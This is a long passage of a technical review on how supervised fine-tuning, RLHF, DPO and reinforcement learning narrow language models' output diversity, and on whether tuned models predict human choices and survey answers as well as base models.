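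There is a good theoretical reason to expect the number of teachers to matter. SFT minimises $\mathrm{KL}(d \,\|\, m)$, where $d$ is the distribution of the training responses, so the ideal student reproduces $d$. If $K$ teachers with distributions $t_k$ supply shares $w_k$ of the responses, then

$$H(d) \le \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k H(t_k) + H(w)$$

The student's entropy can exceed the teachers' average entropy by at most the entropy of the teachers' shares. For two teachers with equal shares, that is $\ln 2$, so the student's effective number of answers can be at most twice that of an average teacher. For ten teachers with equal shares, it can be at most ten times as large.

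Teachers add this much only if their answers don't overlap. If both teachers answer the pet question with 93.4% dog, 6.3% cat and 0.3% rabbit, the student will too. If the second teacher favours "cat" as strongly as the first favours "dog", the student will give the two answers about equally often. Since models from different developers often share a favourite answer, ten real teachers would probably add far less than the limit.

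SFT penalises a model for omitting an answer only if that answer appears in the training data. A base model's rarer answers can therefore disappear during SFT without anyone judging them to be bad.

Researchers can sometimes trace a habit to particular examples. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a recurring character called Elias and a recurring lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. Xu and colleagues' control, in which further training on web pages restored much of the human score, also fits this account.

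### Does hiding the reasoning bring variety back?

A Think model writes a long chain of reasoning before each answer, and those chains might all lead to similar answers. If so, the answers should become more varied again when the model skips the reasoning. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty block where the reasoning would normally go.

On 12 of the 15 tasks, the average embedding distance between the fully trained Think model's answers was 0.118 with or without the reasoning, compared with 0.313 for the base model. Without the reasoning, accuracy on HumanEval fell by 32 points, but the answers stayed just as close together. This suggests that training had narrowed the model's distribution over answers and not only the reasoning that leads to them. The Instruct models, which don't write out their reasoning, had similarly narrow distributions.

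Hiding the reasoning did restore some variety in summaries, although Karouzos and colleagues state that it never did. In their results for summaries of Reddit posts, the distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. It also rose for both kinds of news summary. But the summaries also got worse. The share of Reddit summaries that the judge preferred to the human-written reference fell from 38% to 13%, so some of the regained variety may just be variety in mistakes.

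In an appendix check, sampling the base model at $T = 0.6$ instead of its recommended settings reduced its variety by about 11%, and Karouzos and colleagues conclude that temperature can't account for a loss of 62%. But they ran the check only on the base model, and its recommended settings include top-p at 0.7, which is already far from unrestricted sampling. A shared $T = 0.6$ may still have reduced variety more in the tuned models, which are more confident. The comparison between the Think and Instruct lines is therefore more reliable than the size of their gap from the base model.

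### How much of the loss is fewer mistakes?

On tasks with checkable answers, a model can lose variety simply by making fewer errors. To separate this from a narrower range of good answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured the embedding distance among all 16 answers, $D_a$, and among only the correct ones, $D_c$. The share of the loss that is narrowing among correct answers is roughly

$$\frac{D_c^{\text{base}} - D_c^{\text{tuned}}}{D_a^{\text{base}} - D_a^{\text{tuned}}}$$

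They put this share at 57 to 64% for maths, under 10% for HumanEval and 83% for IFEval, which tests instruction following. The 38% they give for MBPP, the other programming test, seems to be a mistake. In their table, $D_a$ falls from 0.291 to 0.089 in the Think line and $D_c$ falls from 0.196 to 0.064, so about 65% of the loss was among correct programs. The figure for the Instruct line is 62%, so the 38% is probably the share due to removed errors.

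The comparison among correct answers can only use problems that a model answered correctly at least twice. The base model meets that condition on fewer problems, probably the easier ones, so the two values of $D_c$ describe different sets of problems.

Voting, which takes the most common of a model's 16 answers to a maths problem, gives a check that doesn't depend on embeddings. It should beat a single attempt if the attempts are partly independent. On GSM8K, voting raised the base model from 56% to 80%, but the Think model only from 93.0% to 93.4%. The Think model had little room to improve, so a fairer comparison uses two models with similar accuracy. On algebra problems, the Think model without its reasoning and an RL-Zero model trained on maths each got about 49% right at the first attempt. Voting added 7 points for the Think model and 15 for the RL-Zero model, whose correct answers were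 about twice as varied.

On TruthfulQA, however, whose questions tend to elicit popular misconceptions, voting lowered the score of every model in the Olmo 3 study. When a model's most common answer is wrong, concentrating on that answer makes the error more consistent.

### What the RLHF objective asks for

SFT copies a distribution, whereas RLHF reshapes one. Its optimum for a given prompt, as in the discussion of detectors, is

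$$m^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, m_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y m_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

To see why, rewrite the objective, which is the average reward minus the KL penalty:

$$\sum_y m(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y m(y) \log \frac{m(y)}{m_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(m \,\|\, m^*)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $m$. The second is never positive and is zero only when $m = m^*$, so $m^*$ is the unique optimum. RLHF multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales.

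The tuned model's probabilities in the pet example come from applying this formula to the human probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Suppose the reward model scores "dog" at 1, "cat" at 0.5 and "rabbit" at 0. With $\beta = 0.25$, the multipliers are $e^4$, $e^2$ and 1, or about 54.6, 7.4 and 1. Multiplying the human probabilities by these gives 32.8, 2.2 and 0.1, which rescale to 93.4%, 6.3% and 0.3%.

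| Rewards for dog, cat, rabbit | $\beta$ | Dog | Cat | Rabbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 1 | 73.3% | 22.2% | 4.5% |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.25 | 93.4% | 6.3% | 0.3% |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.1 | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0.0008% |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 66.5% | 33.3% | 0.2% |
| 1, 1, 1 | any | 60% | 30% | 10% |

When two answers get the same reward, their multipliers are equal, so the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. In the fifth row, "dog" remains twice as likely as "cat" whatever the value of $\beta$. If a reward only marks answers as right or wrong, the ideal result is close to the starting model with its wrong answers removed.

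As long as $\beta$ is above zero, every answer the starting model could give keeps a nonzero probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. That is true in the strict sense, but a user of the model with $\beta = 0.1$ would see "rabbit" only about once in 130,000 answers.

Without a penalty, the optimum is a model that produces only its highest-scoring text. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that this is undesirable even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly, because a language model should be able to write more than one thing, however good that one thing is. The problem would exist without bad reward models or poor exploration, though both can make it worse.

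### Is the objective designed to collapse?

Many researchers attribute the loss of variety to the direction of the KL divergence. RLHF uses the reverse KL divergence, which puts the model's distribution first and is known for fitting one peak of a target distribution that has several. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) applies this explanation to reinforcement learning for reasoning.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues dispute this in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025; ICLR 2026). The one-peak behaviour appears when the model is too simple to match its target, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two humps. A flexible model can match a target with several peaks using either version of the divergence. They argue that the problem is the target itself, because under common settings $m^*$ has only one peak, so even a perfect optimiser with unlimited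 computing power would produce a narrow model.

Their argument rests on the log ratio of two answers' probabilities at the optimum:

$$\log \frac{m^*(y_1)}{m^*(y_2)} = \log \frac{m_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{m_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

A small $\beta$ exponentially magnifies any difference in reward. With $\beta = 0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies an answer's relative probability by $e^{100}$, or more than $10^{43}$. If the rewards are equal, the answers' relative probabilities stay the same, so a correct answer that the starting model rarely gave stays rare. Only one value of $\beta$ makes two answers with different rewards equally likely. If "cat" scored 0.1 higher than "dog", that value would be $0.1/\ln 2$, or about 0.14. The model would favour "cat" below that value and "dog" above it.

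An experiment on the equal-reward case trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random integer that was either 1 or 2. Both numbers earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. Across a range of penalties, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended with the model giving the same number every time. Most settled on 1, which the model had favoured from the start.

The formula explains only part of this. It predicts that 1 stays more likely than 2 by the original ratio, which would look like collapse if the model already wrote 1 nearly every time. But some runs settled on 2, the less likely number, which the formula never predicts. Those runs moved away from the optimum, so the training process itself must also have narrowed the output.

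### How training can overshoot the optimum

Training on reward can widen the gap between two equally good answers when the model already gives one more often. A model turns a score for each answer, its logit, into a probability. Plain gradient ascent on the average reward changes each logit in proportion to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. Suppose the model answers "dog" with probability 0.6, "cat" with probability 0.3 and "rabbit" with probability 0.1, and that "dog" and "cat" both earn 1 while "rabbit" earns 0. The average reward is 0.9, so the increase in the logit is proportional to 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.06, for "dog" and 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.03, for "cat". This makes "dog" even more likely relative to "cat".

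*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward inherently leads to collapse, and that weak penalties and poor exploration are incomplete explanations. The argument is directly relevant to Olmo 3, whose reinforcement learning used no KL penalty, so the formula for $m^*$ doesn't describe that stage.

Chance can add to the effect. In practice, training estimates the gradient from a limited number of sampled answers, and an answer that isn't sampled can't earn a reward. If sixteen answers are sampled, one with a probability of 10% will be missing nearly a fifth of the time. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) suggests that this random variation accumulates over repeated updates until the target distribution itself has lost entropy.

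*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another reason, which applies when a model can't represent the ideal target. Suppose the target is varied answers that are always valid, but the model can only give varied answers that are valid 97% of the time or repeat one answer that is valid 99.9% of the time. Repetition earns 0.029 more reward but moves the model further from its starting point, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for that distance. If the extra distance is 3 nats, the training objective favors repetition whenever $0.029/\beta$ is greater than 3, which means $\beta$ is below about 0.01. The paper offers this as a qualitative prediction.

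In practice, reinforcement learning often stops long before any of these end points. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B, apparently the released chat model, on real user requests, using a reward model. Its average number of functionally different answers went from 4.01 to 3.96 with one standard algorithm and 3.88 with another, with a standard error of about 0.25. Embedding distance fell by 12 or 13%. The factor of $10^{43}$ at the optimum is therefore a poor guide to how far an actual training run will move a model.

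The formula also can't explain why a stronger KL penalty reduced variety in the summaries from Kirk and colleagues' models. Either their runs were far from the optimum or something else in the training caused the drop.

### From a slim majority to near-unanimity

The reward in RLHF comes from comparisons, so a share $p$ of raters preferring one answer to another becomes a score gap of $\ln(p/(1-p))$. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the metaphor of time as a river and 40% prefer a thief, and that the starting model uses each half the time. At the optimum, the odds of a river are

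$$\frac{m^*(\text{river})}{m^*(\text{thief})} = \frac{m_{\text{ref}}(\text{river})}{m_{\text{ref}}(\text{thief})} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the model writes about rivers 60% of the time, which matches the raters' preferences. This rises to 84% with $\beta = 0.25$ and 98% with $\beta = 0.1$. At 98%, the model almost never writes what the minority prefers, even though they make up 40% of raters and the reward model has measured their preferences correctly.

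*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme case preference collapse and attributes it to the KL penalty. Even with $\beta = 1$, the trained model reproduces the raters' split only if the starting model is neutral. If the starting model already writes about rivers 80% of the time, the trained model does so 86% of the time, because the objective combines the starting model's probabilities with the raters' preferences.

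The same arithmetic applies to unintended preferences. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that the emotional arcs and openings of models' stories became less varied even with training methods designed to protect diversity. The paper's preliminary explanation is that training amplifies preferences implicit in the reward. A slight preference for hopeful endings could therefore lead a model to end nearly every story hopefully.

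### What DPO adds

DPO has the same optimum as RLHF in theory, so preference collapse applies to it too. Learning from fixed pairs causes further problems. If the data include raters' split votes on a pair, the loss is lowest at a finite gap between the two responses' log-probabilities. But if each pair appears with only one verdict, the loss keeps falling as the preferred response gains on the rejected one, so the gap grows until training ends.

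The DPO loss also doesn't determine which answers gain probability. Suppose the data contain a single pair, in which the rater preferred "cat" to "rabbit". A model that moves from 60% "dog", 30% "cat" and 10% "rabbit" to 79% "dog", 20% "cat" and 1% "rabbit" has a lower loss, because "cat" is now 20 times as likely as "rabbit" instead of three times. But "cat" has become less likely, and "dog", which the rater never saw, has become more likely. Karouzos and colleagues cite work on this effect, known as likelihood displacement, and on DPO's tendency to lower the probability of rejected responses more than it raises that of preferred ones.

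Neither effect explains why DPO removed so much more variety from Olmo 3's Instruct line than from its Think line. Karouzos and colleagues argue that the Think model had already collapsed, and that its preferred and rejected responses were both close to what it would have generated anyway, so DPO's gradients were small. But a model is identical to its reference when DPO begins, so the loss initially weights every pair equally, whether or not the model has collapsed.

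Having less variety to lose after SFT doesn't fully explain the Think line's smaller drop during DPO either, because DPO removed only about 11% of what that line had left, compared with 37% for the Instruct line. The preference data also differed. The Instruct line had about 260,000 pairs, including some judged by a GPT model, while the Think line had about 200,000. The two lines finished with similar amounts of variety, which suggests a common lower limit, but swapping their preference data would be a more direct test.

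### Do raters prefer typical text?

The loss of variety might also begin with the raters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines typicality bias as a systematic preference for familiar text over new alternatives, and attributes the resulting collapse to the preference data as well as the algorithm.

A short derivation shows what such a bias would do. Suppose raters add to an answer's true merit $r(y)$ a bonus of $\alpha \log m_{\text{ref}}(y)$, which is larger the more likely the answer already was. Putting this total into the formula for the optimum gives

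$$m^*(y) \propto m_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1 + \alpha/\beta}\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The distribution now sharpens even when all the answers have equal merit. With $\alpha = \beta$, the pet probabilities become 78%, 20% and 2%, the same as sampling the original model at $T = 0.5$. This would explain why answers narrow in cases where the equal-reward formula predicts no narrowing. The sharpening applies to whole answers rather than to single tokens, as a sampler's temperature does.

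Some evidence suggests that raters prefer typical text. In West and Potts's poetry contest, people's overall preference correlated with pleasantness and hardly at all with originality. But a preference for typical text can't explain all the effects of post-training. A preference for likely text alone would leave the model's ranking of answers unchanged, whereas Binz and colleagues found that post-training changed which option models ranked first. Chatbot voters also like headings and bullet points, which aren't typical of most human prose.

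Which text is typical also depends on the starting model. RLHF starts from the SFT model, so a bias towards that model's most likely text would strengthen whatever the SFT data had already made common.

### Why studies blame different stages

In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony and colleagues trained a series of models under controlled conditions and measured the variety of their output after each step. They found that SFT and reward-based training affect token-level variety and the variety of finished outputs differently. Karouzos and colleagues say that O'Mahony and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the reward step, at least for creative tasks. Studies may therefore disagree about which stage is responsible partly because they measure variety differently.

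Other studies attribute the change to SFT. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that SFT made a model more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt but quickly lowered the chance that at least one of many attempts would succeed. Reinforcement learning afterwards didn't restore that chance. In contrast, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes a study by Liu, which found that SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it.

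The Olmo 3 results help reconcile these findings. The stage that first trains a model towards a narrow set of answers removes most of the variety, leaving less for later stages to remove. For example, a reasoning model that learns from two teachers will lose its variety during SFT, while a model with broad SFT data will lose more of it during preference training. A study that starts from an SFT model, as Kirk and colleagues' did, can only detect losses from later stages.

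Results from the Tülu 3 family look similar. In West and Potts's hide-and-seek game, SFT and DPO each made the model much easier to find, by similar amounts, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards had almost no further effect.

We can't tell from Olmo 3 or Tülu 3 how much damage classic RLHF does, with its learned reward model and KL penalty, because both models use DPO for preferences and verifiable rewards for reinforcement learning. There is even less evidence on detectability, since only Xu and Zubiaga's comparison separated SFT from RLHF, and its two tasks gave different results. Running current detectors on every published Olmo 3 version would show whether the model's text becomes recognisable at the same stage as it loses variety.

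## Do tuned models also predict human choices less well?

The evidence so far is mostly about the text that models write. Researchers also use language models to predict what people will choose in an experiment or a survey, and a model that writes like a chatbot could still predict those choices well. Binz and colleagues tested this on a very large scale and found that tuned models predict people's answers slightly but consistently worse than the base models they came from.

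### Scoring a model on people's answers

Their dataset, Psych-201, contains nearly 26 million answers from about 208,000 people in hundreds of experiments. Each record is a plain-text transcript of one person's whole session, including the instructions and every answer. In one experiment, people see strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and press one key for real words and another for invented ones. The model reads the transcript up to each answer, and the researchers record the probability it gives to the person's answer. They used only participants whose data they had set aside for testing.

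The score is the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural log of that probability, averaged over answers. Suppose an experiment offers two slot machines and 70% of people choose the left one. The table shows how four models would score.

| Model's probability for "left" | Average negative log-likelihood | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.61 | 70% |
| 50% | 0.69 | 50% |
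| 40% | 0.79 | 30% |
| 95% | 0.93 | 70% |

The score is the same loss used in pretraining, computed only on the participants' answers, so lower is better. The model that matches the 70–30 split gets the best possible score. The last model correctly favours the more popular option but scores worse than a coin toss, because it assigns only a 5% probability to a choice that 30% of people make.

The base model Qwen2.5-72B did best in the study, averaging 1.557, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 21% for the person's answer. Random guessing would give 50% with two options, but less in the many experiments that offer more options or ask for a word.

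### A small gap that appears almost everywhere

Binz and colleagues compared base and tuned models from the Qwen, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, and the base model predicted human choices better in almost every direct comparison. They express each gap as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. The average gap was 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step, 0.11 for instruction-tuned models and 0.07 for models extended to handle images.

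By the usual conventions, these effects are small. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a $d$ of 0.14 would mean that a random score from the base model beats a random score from the reasoning model 54% of the time. But some people and tasks are much harder to predict than others for either model. That variation widens the spread of scores and makes $d$ small even when one model is reliably better.

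The gap appeared in every kind of experiment. According to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, the gap averaged 0.06 for economic games, 0.12 for reasoning and 0.18 for psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models do well on language tasks because they are trained to model human language, and that post-training moves them away from this goal. On reasoning tasks, people rely on shortcuts and make systematic errors. Rewarding a model for correct answers may train it not to make these errors, even though making them helps it predict people's choices.

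In the Qwen family, the gap between base and tuned models has grown with each generation, from 0.02 in Qwen2 and 0.04 in Qwen2.5 to 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same period, so newer tuned models don't necessarily predict people worse than older ones did. Developers have intensified post-training, which is a natural explanation for the growing gap, but four generations from one company aren't enough to establish it. The training data for newer base models may also include more of the published research on these experiments.

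### Is it only overconfidence?

Overconfidence alone would worsen a model's score but not its accuracy (the share of choices it predicts correctly), as the rows for 70% and 95% show. The tuned models were also less accurate than the base models in the experiments with a fixed set of options, so overconfidence can't be the whole explanation.

The accuracy test doesn't show how much of the gap overconfidence explains. Researchers could measure this by fitting a temperature to each model's probabilities to remove excess confidence, then scoring them to see how much of the gap remains.

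*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reached a similar conclusion about ordinary text. The study measured how well Llama 2 and OLMo models predicted the next token in nine collections of text, before and after RLHF. Its measure was perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average negative log-likelihood per token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Perplexity was higher after RLHF on all nine collections, including conversations of the kind used to train assistants. It was still higher for the tuned models after the researchers trained both versions further on each collection.

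Li and colleagues also checked whether the tuned models still ranked possible next words correctly. They gave the Llama 2 models story passages without the last word and counted how many wrong words each model ranked above the right one. After tuning, the average rose from 7.6 to 10.0 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 6.2 to 8.6 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Like accuracy, this count does not depend on how confident a model is.

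They suggest that some loss is unavoidable because a model has to predict its own later sentences to write a long, coherent answer, so it keeps to text it finds predictable. The tuned models gave their top token an average probability of nearly 0.9 when continuing their own text, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models. This is a plausible explanation of why predicting and acting might conflict, but the experiments covered only two model families and didn't test whether a different kind of post-training would avoid the conflict.

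*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to conversation, using seven newer pairs of models. Each model wrote the human participant's next reply in a dialogue. The base models predicted the real human replies about as well as they predicted their own, while the tuned models predicted the human replies much less well than their own.

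In one of their examples, a person or model plays a user who is planning a trip and has a private list of wishes. When the assistant opened by asking how things were going, the person and the base model both just said they were fine. The tuned model immediately asked for places with outdoor seating. Across model families, tuned models mentioned three to seven times as many of their wishes per turn as people or base models did.

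### Survey answers

The best-known early study of human answers is Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys of the US public and compared nine models' probabilities for the options with the answers people gave. With $N$ ordered options, the score for a question is

$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

where $W$ is the average number of steps by which probability has to move to turn one set of answers into the other. If 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of people choose the four options from "a great deal" to "not at all", a model that always says "a great deal" has $W = 1$ and scores 0.67.

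OpenAI's tuned models matched the public's answers less well than its base models. For similarity to political moderates' answers, for example, the base model davinci scored 0.79 and the tuned text-davinci-003 scored 0.71. The tuned model usually assigned more than 99% of the probability to one option. Its answers resembled the most common view among liberals and moderates but did not reflect the disagreement within those groups. Asking the models to answer as a member of a particular group helped most of them a little, but none of the differences between groups disappeared.

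A model can score well without having learned much. In the example above, a model that gives each option 25% without reading the question scores 0.83, well above the one that picks the most popular answer. Ada, a small base model, scored highest for every political and income group, and it was also the only model that didn't improve when asked to answer as a group member. So part of the base models' lead may come from evenly spread guesses rather than knowledge of public opinion. Tuning also didn't always lower scores, since a tuned model from another company, AI21 Labs, scored about as well as that company's base models.

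### Where tuned models predict better

Tuned models sometimes predict human choices at least as well as base models do. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared the base and tuned models in each of 120 pairs by how well their probabilities correlated with people's decisions in games.

| Decisions | Pairs won by the base model | Pairs won by the tuned model |
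|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, over several rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion, over several rounds | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation, over several rounds | 25 | 1 |
| Matrix games, repeated ten times | 81 | 13 |
| Matrix games, played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In a matrix game, such as the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time and a table gives their payoffs. The base models predicted people's choices much better when people played such games repeatedly, but the tuned models did better when people played once. Prompt format doesn't explain the base models' lead in the repeated settings, because they still won about five times as many comparisons as the tuned models when both received the same format. Telling the models to predict what a human would do didn't help the tuned ones. With that instruction, they won 3 of 108 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation.

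Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training teaches a model how people should behave, which helps it predict their choices well only when they behave that way. In one-shot games, people's choices correlated fairly well (0.62) with the Nash equilibrium, where neither player could gain by changing only their own choice. The tuned models' predictions correlated more strongly with that equilibrium than the base models' did (0.41 versus 0.28 on average). Over many rounds, people also retaliate, return favours and build reputations, which the equilibrium of a single round doesn't account for.

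But the results also fit a simpler explanation, that base models are better at continuing a record of earlier choices. In the first round of bargaining, with no record yet, the tuned models won the comparison 61 to 32. From the second round on, the base models won 82 to 4. Most answers in Psych-201 also follow earlier answers by the same person. That could be why Binz and colleagues found a gap even in risky choices, while Shapira and colleagues found that tuned models do better on single lotteries. Measuring the gap again with the earlier answers removed from the Psych-201 transcripts would help to separate the two explanations.

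The difference between one-shot and repeated games may also explain why the gap in Psych-201 is smallest for economic games. That category includes both types of matrix game that Shapira and colleagues used, so gains on one may partly cancel losses on the other.

### Does it help to describe the person?

Researchers who simulate people with language models often begin the prompt with a profile. Binz and colleagues tried this as a short interview that gave the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results, when available. The profile barely changed the scores of either base or tuned models ($d$ between −0.02 and 0.02). It didn't help even in experiments on development, where age is known to affect people's choices.

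This result concerns individuals. A profile could still help a model match the average of a group, as it did modestly in the survey study. The test is also hard for profiles because the transcripts include a person's earlier choices. After fifty choices between slot machines, those probably predict the next choice better than age does, so a profile might help more at the start of a session.

A few demographic facts fit many different people. Kang and colleagues report that a base model can also pick up a persona from short samples of a person's dialogue. In Pagan and colleagues' study of social media replies, giving a model examples of a user's earlier replies made its replies harder to detect, while describing the user made little difference.

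### Models trained on human choices

Post-training on human choices can also improve prediction. *Centaur* (2024) describes a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201. Psych-101 contains more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The model predicted the choices of new participants better than existing cognitive models, which psychologists write by hand for particular tasks. Binz and colleagues then tested Centaur on experiments that were in Psych-201 but not in its training data, and found an improvement of $d = 0.28$ (standard error 0.10). This is about twice the average loss from reasoning training, although the standard error leaves the exact size quite uncertain.

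Centaur may have gained partly from learning what these transcripts look like, since its training data came from the same collection. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critique, argues that interpreting a fine-tuned model's results requires looking carefully at its training data. Centaur also isn't an assistant, so its success doesn't show that one model can be both helpful and good at predicting people.

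Good predictions are also possible without fine-tuning. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes a method by Rmus and colleagues in which a language model writes cognitive models as computer code. These programs matched or beat Centaur. A language model can therefore help predict what people do without giving human-like answers itself.

A newer model, Chiron, was trained on questionnaires, personal writing and social science experiments. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) report that it predicted individuals' answers with an average accuracy of 0.504 across 29 areas of behaviour, compared with 0.393 to 0.418 for leading general-purpose models.

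The difference was much larger for simulated experiments, which estimate how strongly a treatment affects a group. The general-purpose models' estimates were off by 1.25 to 3.90 on average, and Chiron's by 0.22. Effect size is the change in the average answer divided by the standard deviation, so a model whose answers vary too little can overstate the effect even when its average answers are right. For example, if a treatment moves people's answers by half a point and those answers have a standard deviation of one point, the true effect is $d = 0.5$. A model that gets the half point right but gives answers with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points would produce an effect of 2.5.

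Ye and colleagues attribute the general models' errors to instruction tuning and preference training, but comparing Chiron with finished chat models doesn't show how the base versions of those chat models would have done. Behaviour-trained models have done less well in other tests. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) agree that general-purpose models underestimate how much people differ, but found that behaviour-trained models were often worse than general-purpose ones at predicting individuals.

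### From one answer to a long task

All these prediction tests use recorded human behaviour. The model reads what a person has done so far and predicts the next step. The person's actual step then goes into the record, whatever the model predicted. When a model acts for itself, its own choices go into the record, so a small difference can lead to a very different outcome.

Suppose that people playing a 20-round game have a 10% chance of stopping cooperation in each round, and that nobody cooperates again after stopping. A model matches them except that its chance of stopping is 2%. On human transcripts, its negative log-likelihood is only about 0.04 per round worse than a perfect model's, and its accuracy is the same. But when the model plays the game, it is still cooperating at the end in 67% of games, compared with 12% for people.

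A good prediction score is therefore weak evidence that a model would act like a person over a long task, which safety arguments based on imitation depend on. The experiments in Psych-201 are also mostly short, structured tasks, whereas developers now give AI agents hours of work.

Base models also have problems. Kang and colleagues warn that they can lose track of a simulated person's intentions over a long conversation. They also note that training text records what people say rather than what they do. People often write about plans they never carry out, so a model asked what someone will do may accurately describe what that person intends without predicting what they actually do. Kang and colleagues recommend asking the simulated person what they have just done instead of what they will do.

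## Can tuned models be brought back towards human variety?

A better prompt can bring out answers that a tuned model no longer gives by default, if the model can still produce them. If training has erased them, developers would have to train the model differently. In their value experiments, Dierking and colleagues call it default collapse when a model's answers to a neutral prompt concentrate on one perspective. In-context steerability is the model's ability to take up another perspective when prompted to.

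### How much can an instruction recover?

One of their questions asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The model counts as steerable on this question only if it picks the matching answer both when told to value predictability and when told to value flexibility. A recognition test asks the model which answer fits each view, without asking it to adopt either. The table shows Llama 3.1's results on new questions, averaged over twelve runs, one for each side of six disagreements.

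| Llama 3.1 | Picks the trained side by default | Follows both sides when told | Recognises both views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After SFT towards one side | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After further training on recognition | 90% | 95% | 94% |

The 0.9% overstates the loss. Dierking and colleagues also instructed the models to take the untrained side in their own words, and had another model rate how well they followed the instruction. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, the average fell only from 6.28 to 5.12.

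When Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO, the default collapsed almost completely at every training strength. Steerability stayed above 80% at the weakest setting but fell below 25% at the strongest.

Disagreement among raters did little to stop the model from defaulting to one side. The researchers simulated this disagreement in RLHF by reversing some of the preference labels. At the strongest setting, when the labels split 75 to 25, the model picked the majority's side on 93% of questions, about the same as with unanimous labels (92%). Even with a 55 to 45 split, it picked the majority's side on 70%.

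On political survey questions, SFT raised recognition of which answer fits which view from 13% to 33%, but steerability fell from 46% to 31%. Poor recognition therefore can't fully explain the loss of steerability.

Dierking and colleagues steered the models with a stated principle, so their results don't show whether examples in the prompt would work better. They cite Sorensen and colleagues (2025), who found released instruction-tuned models less steerable than their base models across a broad set of tasks, including some that ask a model to imitate a person from a few of that person's answers. Examples still help to some extent. In Pagan and colleagues' study, adding a user's earlier replies made the models a little harder to detect.

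### Asking for several answers at once

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt that requests several responses and their probabilities, instead of one that describes a perspective. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, rather than a single joke. A collapsed model tends to give the most typical response to any prompt, but when the prompt requests a distribution, that response is a spread of answers.

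In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as the output from a direct request, and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. More capable models gained more. Quality fell when Zhang and colleagues requested too many answers in a single prompt, so they spread the answers over several requests.

The method seems to increase variety mainly by keeping the earlier answers in view, and the probabilities may not be needed. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for all the answers a model could give, and concluded that the plain request does about as well or better. On simple questions with up to 100 answers, GPT-4o's coverage was 92.8% with the plain request and 87.2% when it also had to state probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. Having earlier answers in view also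 helped the models in NoveltyBench.

Stated probabilities are more useful for matching how often people give each answer. *CogGym* (2026), a comparison of human and machine cognition, had Gemini 3.1 Pro predict the distribution of people's responses and, separately, respond ten times itself. In text experiments, the median divergence from the human distribution was 0.11 for the predictions and 0.29 for the repeated responses. The predictions were closer in 91% of these experiments.

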